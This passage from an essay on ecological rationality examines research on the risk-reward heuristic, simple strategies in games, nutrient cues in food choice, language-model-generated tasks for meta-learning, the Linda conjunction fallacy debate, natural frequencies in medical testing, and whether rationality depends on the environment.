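However, the guesses fell far less than the heuristic requires. Between a prize of $2.50 and one of $20, the fair odds of winning drop from 4:1 to 1:9, a factor of 36. The trend Pleskac and Hertwig fitted to the students' guesses implies a factor of about 1.5. The students were too pessimistic about small prizes and too optimistic about large ones, and 85% paid to play for $20, compared with 58% for $2.50. An online version with 196 people and imaginary money produced an even weaker trend. People evidently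 know that big prizes are rare, but these results are weak evidence that they calculate anything like l / (l + g).

Pleskac and Hertwig also present the result as evidence against subjective expected utility theory, in which a person's probabilities should not depend on the payoffs. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because a large prize is evidence about the kind of lottery the organiser can afford to run, and a perfectly consistent person would take that into account when judging the chance of winning.

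A third experiment concerned *ambiguity aversion*, people's preference for known over unknown probabilities. Students in Basel could bet on drawing a red marble from an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles or from an urn with an unknown mixture. With a prize of 10 francs, 63% chose the known urn, and with 1,000 francs 81% did. The increase makes sense if people suspect that an urn offering 1,000 francs contains few red marbles. They should then prefer the unknown urn when they bet on black, but Pleskac and Hertwig found that people usually choose the known urn whichever color they bet on. The heuristic can therefore explain only part of ambiguity aversion.

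People can also learn a new relation without feedback. Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christina Leuker and three co-workers asked participants to price gambles. Large payoffs had low probabilities in one group and high probabilities in a second, while payoff and probability were unrelated in a third. Nobody told participants about the relation. They then chose between a sure amount and a larger payoff with an unknown probability. When that payoff was high, people from the second group took the gamble about three times in five, and people from the first about one time in five. The link between large payoffs and high probabilities was harder to learn, perhaps because it contradicts what people know from elsewhere. The experiment answers the review's question only for a simple relation between two visible numbers, which is much easier to learn than the validities of nine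 cues.

### How competition links size and chance

In 2021, Timothy Pleskac and his colleagues borrowed an idea from the study of animals to explain when the relation should appear. Animals that can move freely between feeding places, and can tell how good each is, should spread out until none would gain by moving. The number of competitors at a place is then proportional to the food there.

Suppose that a place has m items of food, each of size s, and n competitors. If n is proportional to s·m, and each competitor's chance of getting an item is proportional to m / n, then

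chance ∝ m / (s·m) = 1 / s.

If two lakes each yield ten fish a day, weighing 1 kg each in one lake and 4 kg each in the other, a hundred anglers will settle with 20 at the first lake and 80 at the second. Each angler then has a 50% chance of a fish at the first lake and a 12.5% chance at the second, so the expected catch at either is half a kilogram. The bigger reward is less likely even though no seller has set a price.

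The theory also implies that the relation should fail in some conditions, such as in a new market where people have not yet had time to spread out, or when something is unlimited, like air, and nobody competes for it. If the anglers judge the lakes poorly and divide 40 to 60, the chances are 25% and about 17%, so the relation is flatter. Pleskac's group listed eight such conditions and found that people's beliefs about money, rented flats and other rewards changed broadly as the theory predicts. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because the theory can be used to predict where the risk–reward heuristic should mislead its users.

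### Simple rules against other players

In 2003, the philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that simple rules could cope with opponents who respond, such as liars. Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig tested this in 2020 with a computer tournament between ten strategies, in which players met once and chose at the same time. They created 969 environments by varying the number of available actions from 2 to 20, the share of payoffs that players did not know from 0 to 80%, and whether the players' interests agreed, conflicted or were unrelated.

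One of the simplest strategies, *Level-1*, is to choose the action with the highest average payoff over everything the opponent might do. Suppose a shopkeeper can open in the town centre, earning 9 if a rival stays away and 1 if the rival comes too, or in a suburb, earning 4 either way. The averages are 5 and 4, so a shopkeeper using Level-1 chooses the centre. This ignores the rival's payoffs, which is a mistake if the rival does better in the centre wherever the shopkeeper opens. A shopkeeper using *Dominance-1* first rules out any choice that is worse for the rival whatever the shopkeeper does, so she expects the rival in the centre and chooses the suburb. Game theorists would look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone, and here the shopkeeper's equilibrium choice is also the suburb.

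Averaged over all environments, Level-1 and Dominance-1 both beat the Nash strategy against an even mix of opponents, against the worst possible opponent, and across all possible mixtures of opponents. Level-1 also gave more stable choices when payoffs were missing. A Nash strategy is the best reply only to someone else who plays it, and many games have several equilibria.

This is good evidence that strategic uncertainty does not by itself make simple rules fail. But the opponents all came from the same ten strategies, one of which was to choose at random, and Level-1 is by definition the best reply to random choice. The payoffs were also random, so the tournament measures which rules do well across many possible games but does not show which games people actually play. Sterelny's own examples, such as detecting lies and unfaithful partners, involve deception and repeated contact, which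 are absent from a game played once.

### Choosing food by a single nutrient

Claassen, Fuławka and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristics for Healthier Food Selection*, examined the supermarket, an environment that people visit every week. They used nutrient data on more than 7,600 products to simulate hundreds of thousands of choices, each based on a single cue. Choosing the product with more fibre, or with more protein, also increased vitamins and minerals. Choosing the product with less energy also reduced sugar and saturated fat. Rules for minimising salt, sugar or saturated fat brought no wider benefit, according to *New preprint examines which simple food heuristics actually work* (2026), a report by SynoSys, a co-author's research group.

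Foods rich in fibre or protein tend to be rich in other useful nutrients, so fibre is a good cue to nutrients that a shopper can't easily check. Low sugar is a poor cue because lentils and potato crisps both contain little sugar. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics in the Real World* concludes that labels should include beneficial nutrients and that consumers should learn rules for finding foods that contain them.

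The success of the low-energy rule shows that avoiding something can also work, if it is the right thing to avoid. The advantage of fibre also depends on counting how many nutrients improve. A rule that reduces only salt may be right for someone whose doctor has told them to cut down on it. Folk rules, such as choosing raw foods or darker grains, brought wider benefits but work only within certain kinds of food. A rule about darker grains cannot help someone choose between two yoghurts, much as the capital cue could not help with most pairs of German cities. The study is closer than the city contests to a problem people really have, but it uses simulated shoppers and does not measure anyone's health.

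### Tasks written by a language model

Measuring environments one at a time is slow. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to produce thousands at once by generating them with a language model, Claude 2. For tasks about learning a relation between two quantities, the model generated the names of a quantity and something that depends on it, such as calorie intake and body weight, and then 20 pairs of numbers. The researchers collected about 10,000 of these tasks, a similar number for sorting things into categories, such as healthy and unhealthy foods, and about 7,000 for each of three versions of choosing between two options.

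They then trained neural networks on these tasks. A network received each task's examples one by one and predicted each answer from the examples before it. After training, the researchers froze the network, so on a new task it could use only the examples it had just received. This procedure approximates Bayesian inference, with the generated tasks as the prior. Jagadish and colleagues call such a network ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference".

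About 75% of the generated relations were straight lines, mostly rising and passing near zero. People learn rising lines most easily, and so did ERMI. Given examples from the middle of a line, ERMI underestimated values outside that range, as people had in an earlier experiment. In the category tasks, different ways of dividing simple shapes had the same order of difficulty for ERMI as for people.

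The researchers also compared ERMI's predictions of individual answers with those of rival models. The first two rows below show the typical error on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other rows show the estimated share of participants whom each model describes best.

| Task | ERMI | Rival models |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a curve through points | 0.13 | 0.16, a similar network trained on hand-made tasks |
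| Extending the curve beyond the points | 0.15 | 0.21, the same network |
| Sorting shapes | 43% | 41%, an older Bayesian model of categories |
| Sorting nonsense words | 32% | 24%, a model that compares new items with remembered ones |
| Choosing between options with two attributes | 73% | 27% for four rivals together |
| Choosing between options with four attributes | 63% | 37% for four rivals together |

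The result for shapes is practically a tie. The rival for curves was also at a disadvantage, because about 99% of its hand-made tasks were straight lines, while two of the three kinds of curve in the experiment were bent. ERMI's lead on the choice tasks is more impressive, because the rivals there included using a single cue, equal weighting and a network trained on problems generated in the same way as the experiment's own.

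In an earlier study, people who knew the order of the cues' importance relied on one cue, people who knew only which direction each cue pointed weighted them equally, and people who knew neither weighted and added them. ERMI's weights followed the same pattern when researchers trained it on three matching versions of the choice task. On a measure that is 0 for equal weights and 0.75 when one of four cues has all the weight, it scored 0.34, 0.07 and 0.18 respectively. In the first version, the network gave the best cue more weight but didn't ignore the rest, so it was not quite using take-the-best.

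### A sample of life or of writing

Jagadish and colleagues claim that their method extends ecological rationality beyond single heuristics, since nobody has to design a separate rule for each kind of task. The claim depends on whether the tasks Claude 2 invented resemble the ones people meet. Brunswik's survey took its situations from one student's day, whereas Claude 2 drew on what people have written. The researchers also told Claude 2 that they wanted material for a psychology experiment in which the answer "should be predictable".

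They compared the generated relations with 60 real data sets and found similar proportions of straight lines. But they had reduced each real data set to one input, chosen by a statistical test that favours inputs with a straight-line relation to the answer, which made straight lines more common in the real data. For the category tasks, they used 28 data sets from a machine-learning benchmark, which were not sampled from daily life either. They had no real data for the choice tasks and compared the generated tasks with one another.

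If people expect quantities to rise together, they will write about quantities that do, and a language model trained on their writing will generate tasks with the same pattern. A network trained on those tasks would then share people's expectations, whether or not those expectations are accurate. Jagadish and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they suggest that the limits of human minds may already be present in the training data. To find out whether people's judgements follow measurements of the world or common belief, researchers would need to test them on tasks in which the two disagree.

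Writing is still part of the environment. People learn about distant cities mainly from what others say and write, which is why newspaper coverage predicted which German cities Americans recognised. A language model may be a reasonable source for such knowledge. It is a worse source for what people learn by handling things, such as the size of a table, which Brunswik's student probably did not need a book to judge.

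Even with a perfect sample, ERMI would not be a toolbox, because it approximates ideal inference from all the examples and cues it receives and has no rules for searching or stopping. Ideal inference and a heuristic can lead to the same choices, as the Bayesian readings of take-the-best showed, but ERMI doesn't explain why Newell's participants stopped buying cues when they did. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that their models largely ignore limits on attention and memory. They also judged ERMI by how closely it matched people's answers, not by how well those answers served people. Their results are therefore better evidence that people's expectations resemble the relations described in writing than that people decide well in the environments they live in.

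## The Linda problem and the standard for calling a judgement rational

Whether people judge well depends on the standard we hold them to, and psychologists have argued about that standard mainly over one short puzzle. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) introduced it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and in her student days she worried about discrimination and social justice and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The participants then say which of two statements is more probable:

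- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of 142 students, 85% judged it more probable that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This breaks the *conjunction rule* of probability theory, which says that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if five women in 100 like Linda work as tellers, at most five can be feminist tellers. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. They explained it by resemblance, as they had people's answers about engineers and lawyers, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

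They also tried several other versions of the question.

| Question | Participants | Favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement | 119 | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 | 56% |

The third version guards against people taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Anyone who reads it that way is not wrong to choose the other statement. Some people evidently do read it that way, since the longer wording lowered the figure by 25 points, but a majority still gave the wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman also showed the two statements to different people, who therefore could not contrast them. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes an average rank among 86 participants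 of 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, with 1 as the most probable.

### What people take "probable" and "and" to mean

The students may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, start from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Under the conjunction rule, Linda's description is irrelevant, because feminist bank tellers are bank tellers whatever it says. A participant who assumes the description is relevant will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it, such as "plausible".

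Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich to find out what they understood by "probability", and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the word to an imaginary participant who knew little German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Twelve of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. But the students explained the word after they had answered, so they may have been justifying their answers.

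A second experiment is better evidence. People who have already used the description to judge how typical a bank teller Linda is will presumably take a further question about probability to mean something else. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that 88% of students broke the conjunction rule when they got only the probability question, and 59% when the typicality question came first. Among students who thought aloud, the figure fell from 82% to 27%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why the two groups differed. But of the 16 students who thought aloud after judging typicality and ranked the feminist bank teller last, only five pointed out that one group contains the other. Seven ranked her last because they mistakenly thought that a bank teller could not be a feminist.

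The bet in Tversky and Kahneman's fourth version does not use the word "probable". A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does, and sometimes when it doesn't, yet 56% preferred the second bet. Comparing this with 85%, the word seems to account for about 29 points. (The bets were hypothetical, and some of the bettors may still have misread "bank teller".)

"And" is ambiguous too. Someone who says "we invited friends and colleagues" has invited both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" in this way, they are right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. When Ralph Hertwig used this phrase in Munich, 30% of the students asked him which meaning he intended. Katya Tentori and two colleagues later checked how their participants had understood "and". Most had taken it to mean people who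 belong to both groups, and many of those still made the conjunction error.

### Whether one person can have a probability

Gigerenzer made a more radical defence in his 1991 chapter, and he also applied it to overconfidence. If probability is a long-run frequency, a single case such as Linda has no probability. The mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us", and gave the example of whether Germany will some day go to war with Liberia. On this view, a student who picks the feminist bank teller has not violated probability theory.

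Gigerenzer concedes that judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller violates theories that treat probability as a degree of belief, including the Bayesian one. His defence is therefore weaker here than it was for overconfidence, where he could appeal to both frequentists and Bayesians. It also doesn't address the betting version of the problem, because a frequentist who refuses to give Linda a probability can still see that a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does.

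Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", the view that no standard applies to judgements about single cases. The philosopher Peter Vranas argues in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (2000) that this misreads him. Gigerenzer's complaint is that the heuristics-and-biases researchers took the existence and content of such standards for granted, not that there are none. This position is more defensible, but he then has to say what the right standard for the Linda problem is.

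### Questions about 100 women, and the 1996 exchange

In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked participants how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. In two experiments, 91% and 83% of participants broke the conjunction rule when they ranked probabilities, but 22% and 17% did when they estimated numbers. Tversky and Kahneman had already reported the effect in 1983, with a fall from 58% to 25% on a question about a health survey.

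Tversky and Kahneman thought the effect arose because mentioning 100 people helps participants see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" is a clearer question than "how probable". When they asked 20 students to paraphrase "frequency", only one of 55 answers was not mathematical, and none of the 20 broke the conjunction rule. Part of the effect arises because participants usually rank probabilities but estimate frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer calculate that this difference accounts for about 30 of the 70 percentage points between the typical results. Errors also become rarer when a question about probability mentions a group of people, which suggests that the group matters as well as the choice between "how many" and "how probable".

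Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in the *Psychological Review* in 1996. They accepted that people who estimate both numbers mostly obey the conjunction rule, but argued that seeing the two side by side reveals the rule. So they had one group of students estimate the number of bank tellers and another the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group's average estimate was significantly higher. They concluded that people still judge by resemblance unless something alerts them to the logic of the question.

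Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never simply claimed that frequencies make all such errors disappear, though the title of his 1991 chapter, *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, makes the misunderstanding understandable. He objected to applying one narrow norm regardless of a problem's content, and called resemblance a vague label that can explain "everything and nothing". The second charge goes too far. Researchers had asked some people to rank statements by how well they fitted a description and others to rank them by probability, and the two orders were the same. The hypothesis that people judge probability by resemblance therefore makes a prediction that could have failed. But it does not specify how people judge resemblance, and Gigerenzer is right that this falls short of a model like the one he built for take-the-best.

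Comparing different groups has its own weakness. Michael Birnbaum showed in 1999 that people who rate how large 9 is give it a higher rating than other people give 221, presumably because they compare 9 with other single digits. No individual believes that 9 is larger. This is less of a problem for the Linda estimates, because a count out of 100 women means the same thing to both groups. If one group's average is 40 and the other's is 25, at least one average is wrong, even if nobody has contradicted themselves.

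### An experiment designed by both sides

Tversky died in 1996. Hertwig and Kahneman continued the dispute by running experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They reported the results in Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (They presented this "adversarial collaboration" as a new method, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Edwin Locke and two opponents had done much the same earlier.)

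The starting point was an experiment in which Hertwig had replaced "and" with a phrase that could not mean bank tellers plus feminists. Students in Munich estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda worked as bank tellers. The estimate rose to 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but it was only 125 when the phrase was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig proposed another phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that it would also remove the error. Kahneman agreed that "who are" would remove it but predicted that "and are" would not. He also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and", and expected it to produce errors.

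Each group of American students estimated one of these numbers out of 100. In the first experiment, each participant also estimated how many of the women were high school teachers. Hertwig suspected that this extra item had distorted the results, so the second experiment left it out. Kahneman then designed the third, with five extra items and an instruction to rank all the items before estimating.

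| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra item | No extra item | Five extra items, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "Bank tellers who are feminists" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| "Feminist bank tellers" | 32.3 | not tested | not tested |

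In the first experiment, all four phrases produced estimates significantly above the estimate for bank tellers, including "who are", which both men had expected to produce no error. Ambiguity about "and" can't explain the result for "feminist bank tellers". Without an extra item, only the ambiguous "and" produced an error, as Hertwig had predicted. With five extra items, the error returned for both phrases tested. A second story, about a rebellious dropout named James who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no errors in the first experiment but the same pattern as the Linda story in the other two.

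Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" is only one cause of the error, and that it had mattered less in the first and third experiments. Kahneman conceded that people do not go by resemblance in some conditions. The second experiment had come as "a complete surprise" to him. He suggested that someone who sees a single item thinks about its wording, while an extra item encourages a quick comparison, but he admitted that he thought of this explanation afterwards. The two agreed that comparison is important. The error was more common among participants whose two estimates added up to 100, although nobody had told them that they should. About two thirds of participants gave such estimates in the first American experiment, but only a third did in Munich.

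Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). According to FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, they found the error for Linda but not for James, and no support for the idea that the ambiguity of "and" causes it. The evidence so far favours Kahneman's view of the wording. But whether the error appears depends so much on the character and the other items on the page that neither side can say how often people make it outside such puzzles.

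### Medical tests in natural frequencies

The same dispute arose over medical tests. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? If the test detects every real case, Bayes' rule gives

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

In 1978, 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School answered this question. Almost half said 95%, and only 18% gave the right answer. Gigerenzer objected that the puzzle does not specify that the person was randomly sampled. Doctors usually test people who have symptoms, and if half of those tested are ill, the chance that someone who tests positive is ill is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. So 95% could be a sensible answer, but the puzzle includes an instruction to assume that nothing is known about the person's symptoms, and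 people more likely just subtracted 5% from 100%.

Random sampling affects people's judgements when they can see it. In the original study of the problem about engineers and lawyers, the researchers made up the personality sketches and told participants that they had drawn them at random. In 1988 Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the problem but had participants draw the sketches from an urn themselves. The participants' answers took much more account of how many engineers there were.

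With the medical test, the largest improvement came from replacing percentages with counts. In a group of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so about one in 51 of those with a positive result is ill. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage called such counts *natural frequencies* in 1995. A doctor would have these counts after seeing 1,000 people and noting the results. The calculation is a / (a + b), where a is the number of ill people who test positive and b is the number of healthy people who do. Percentages are calculated separately for the ill and healthy groups, so the reader has to multiply each by the size of its group before comparing them.

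Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave both versions to Stanford undergraduates in 1990, and 12% found the answer from percentages and 76% from counts. When students also marked the ill people and the positive tests on a page of 100 squares, 23 of 25 got it right. These success rates were unusually high. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 226 results from 35 articles and estimated that people solve about 4% of such problems when given probabilities and still only 24% when given natural frequencies.

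Researchers disagree about why counts help. According to the *nested-sets* explanation, whose supporters include David Over, counts show that the ill people with a positive test are a subset of everyone with a positive test. If so, percentages that show this subset should help too. For instance, if 0.1% of people are ill and test positive, and 5.1% test positive in all, the answer is 0.1 / 5.1, or about 2%. McDowell and Jacobs found that presenting the numbers in this shorter way, or adding a picture, improved performance with both counts and percentages. This is evidence against the idea that the mind can only reason well about counts, which Cosmides and Tooby had defended on evolutionary grounds. It is compatible with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's main argument, that natural frequencies make the arithmetic easier, because the arithmetic is easier precisely when the subsets are visible.

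In this research, Gigerenzer counts an answer as correct when it agrees with Bayes' rule, so he uses the standard of coherence that he criticises elsewhere. He objects only to applying that standard everywhere.

### Where the axioms apply

The usual theory of rational choice rests on *axioms*, rules such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C". The statistician Leonard Savage, who published one of the standard sets of axioms in 1954, limited the theory to what he called small worlds, in which a person knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. He thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to planning a picnic, where something unforeseen can happen, or to chess, where nobody can work through all the possibilities.

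Gigerenzer builds on this in *The rationality wars*. Roulette is a small world with known probabilities, and a loaded die is one with unknown probabilities. Launching a new product is not a small world, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Other problems are well defined but too large to solve. A round trip through n towns has (n − 1)! / 2 possible routes, which is 181,440 for ten towns and more than the number of atoms in the universe for 61. Nobody can maximise expected utility in either kind of problem, so Gigerenzer proposes judging a rule by how well it works. Brighton (2019), in *Beyond quantified ignorance*, reaches the same conclusion from statistics, arguing that a method can be optimal only if the uncertainty has been quantified, and that otherwise we should ask how well it predicts.

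This is a good reason not to call someone irrational for using a simple rule to choose a career, but it doesn't help with the Linda problem. That problem is a small world, because Linda either is or isn't a bank teller and either is or isn't a feminist. The conjunction rule also holds in large worlds, since no unforeseen event could make feminist bank tellers outnumber bank tellers. To defend the 85%, Gigerenzer therefore has to rely entirely on his argument about what "probable" means.

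### What incoherence costs

If incoherence is a serious fault, it should do some harm. Textbooks illustrate the harm with the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, and would end up with B again and less money. In 2016 Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for evidence of this and found over 100 studies in which people had circular preferences, but none in which anyone had become a money pump. A search of more than 1,000 articles on other violations, including those of the conjunction rule, also found no evidence of harm.

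The finding mostly reflects a lack of tests. Of the articles on preference reversals, a much-studied kind of inconsistency, only four had examined whether the reversals cost people anything. In those four, the reversals largely disappeared when people received feedback or when others could profit from them, which suggests that inconsistency can be costly enough for people to correct it. Better evidence comes from the economists who had relied on their doctors about prostate screening. Nathan Berg and his colleagues compared the consistency of the economists' probability judgements with the accuracy of their beliefs about the test. The correlation was about zero, and the most consistent economist had the most false beliefs.

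Some philosophers argue that even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to be coherent. James Joyce made this argument in 1998, building on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose we score each probability by its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false, so that lower scores are better. A person gives "bank teller" 25% and "feminist bank teller" 40%, like the averages in the first American experiment. If she replaces both numbers with their average, 32.5%, her beliefs become coherent and her total score improves whatever Linda turns out to be.

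| Linda is | Penalty for 25% and 40% | Penalty for 32.5% and 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| a feminist bank teller | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| a bank teller but no feminist | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| not a bank teller | 0.22 | 0.21 |

By the theorem, such an improvement always exists for someone with incoherent probabilities and never for someone with coherent ones. Perfect accuracy therefore requires coherence, but a coherent person is not necessarily more accurate than an incoherent one. Someone who coherently gives a 90% probability to Linda being a bank teller and 80% to her being a feminist bank teller gets a penalty of 1.45 if she isn't a bank teller. Knowing how few women are bank tellers improves accuracy far more than obeying the conjunction rule, which reduces the penalty by only 0.01 in two of the three rows of the table. Coherence is a useful check on beliefs a person already has, so it supplements correspondence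 rather than competing with it.

In 2002 the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued that the two camps hardly disagree. One says that people often depart from the rules of probability and the other says that they often follow them, and both can be true. Gigerenzer rejects this view. He thinks the dispute is about what good reasoning is, and that how often people depart from a rule does not matter until we know whether the rule applies. The 2001 collaboration supports the philosophers, since Hertwig and Kahneman agreed about much of the evidence. Gigerenzer is right that agreement about the evidence would not settle the standard. However, neither side has defended someone who understands the bet on Linda and still takes the worse ticket.

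### Which environment counts

Judging rationality by fit instead of coherence raises a new problem, because we have to say which environment a way of thinking should fit. A student in Konstanz who judged cities by their soccer teams did well on random pairs but would have done badly on a quiz full of exceptions. The rule fits German cities but not the quiz, and the student was in both environments at once. Similarly, Bröder and Schiffer's participants had a rule that worked well for 80 choices and then, without warning for many of them, worked badly, although their thinking had not changed.

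One answer is to judge a rule by the environment that is normal for the person using it, which would excuse the student who meets a tricky quiz. But what is normal changes, and a patient who moves to a country where doctors fear lawsuits has to live with the new conditions. Another answer is to say only that a rule is rational in one environment and not in another. That describes the rules accurately, but it does not tell us whether to criticise the person, which is what most people want to know when they call somebody irrational.

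Most accounts of ecological rationality are *externalist*, meaning that whether a person is rational depends partly on facts the person may be unable to discover. So is *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Suppose two patients have the same knowledge and the same trust in their doctors, but only one of the doctors fears lawsuits, and neither patient can tell. On an externalist account, one patient is rational and the other is not, though they reasoned identically. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In its favour, externalism explains how tennis amateurs can make sensible forecasts by picking the name they recognise, even if they could not say why that works.

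Thorstad (2026), in *Ecological rationality without externalism*, tries to keep the idea that rationality depends on the environment without this consequence. Such an account has to base its verdict on something within the person's reach, such as the evidence available to the patients, who would then be equally rational. The difficulty is still explaining why one of them gets a needless operation. Thorstad applies his account to people in poverty traps, in which being poor forces choices that keep a person poor. Taking an expensive loan to repair the car that gets one to work might be an example. Jennifer Morton has argued that the norms of practical reasoning depend on how rich or poor a person is, while others reply that some of these choices are irrational and that the useful task is to find their causes. A theory that ties rationality to the environment seems to imply that Morton is right,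 but only if a person's poverty counts as part of the environment and not as one of its results.

### Vernon Smith's markets

The economist Vernon Smith applies the term "ecological rationality" to markets and customs rather than to one person's way of deciding, and in his Nobel lecture he traced it to cultural and biological evolution. Dekker and Remic (2018), in *Two types of ecological rationality*, point out that Smith and Gigerenzer cite each other as if they meant the same thing. But Smith asks whether institutions lead people with limited knowledge to good collective results.

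Smith's first experiment was a classroom market. Each seller had a private minimum price and each buyer a private maximum, and they walked around and bargained. Suppose five sellers have minimums of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5, and five buyers have maximums of the same amounts. At $3, three sellers want to sell and three buyers want to buy, so economic theory predicts three sales at that price. In Smith's markets, prices moved towards the predicted level as people traded, although no trader knew the others' limits. He called the outcome rational because the market reached that price, whether or not each person had chosen well.

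Dekker and Remic trace Gigerenzer's sense of ecological rationality to Brunswik, and Smith's to the idea that groups and institutions can do some of the thinking. They consider the two senses as different from each other as either is from the heuristics-and-biases programme. That may be an overstatement, since the outcome of Todd and Miller's mate search also depends on the rules everyone follows. But a market can be rational in Smith's sense even though some traders sold too cheaply, and a patient's trust can be rational in Gigerenzer's sense even though the medical system around him wastes a lot of money.
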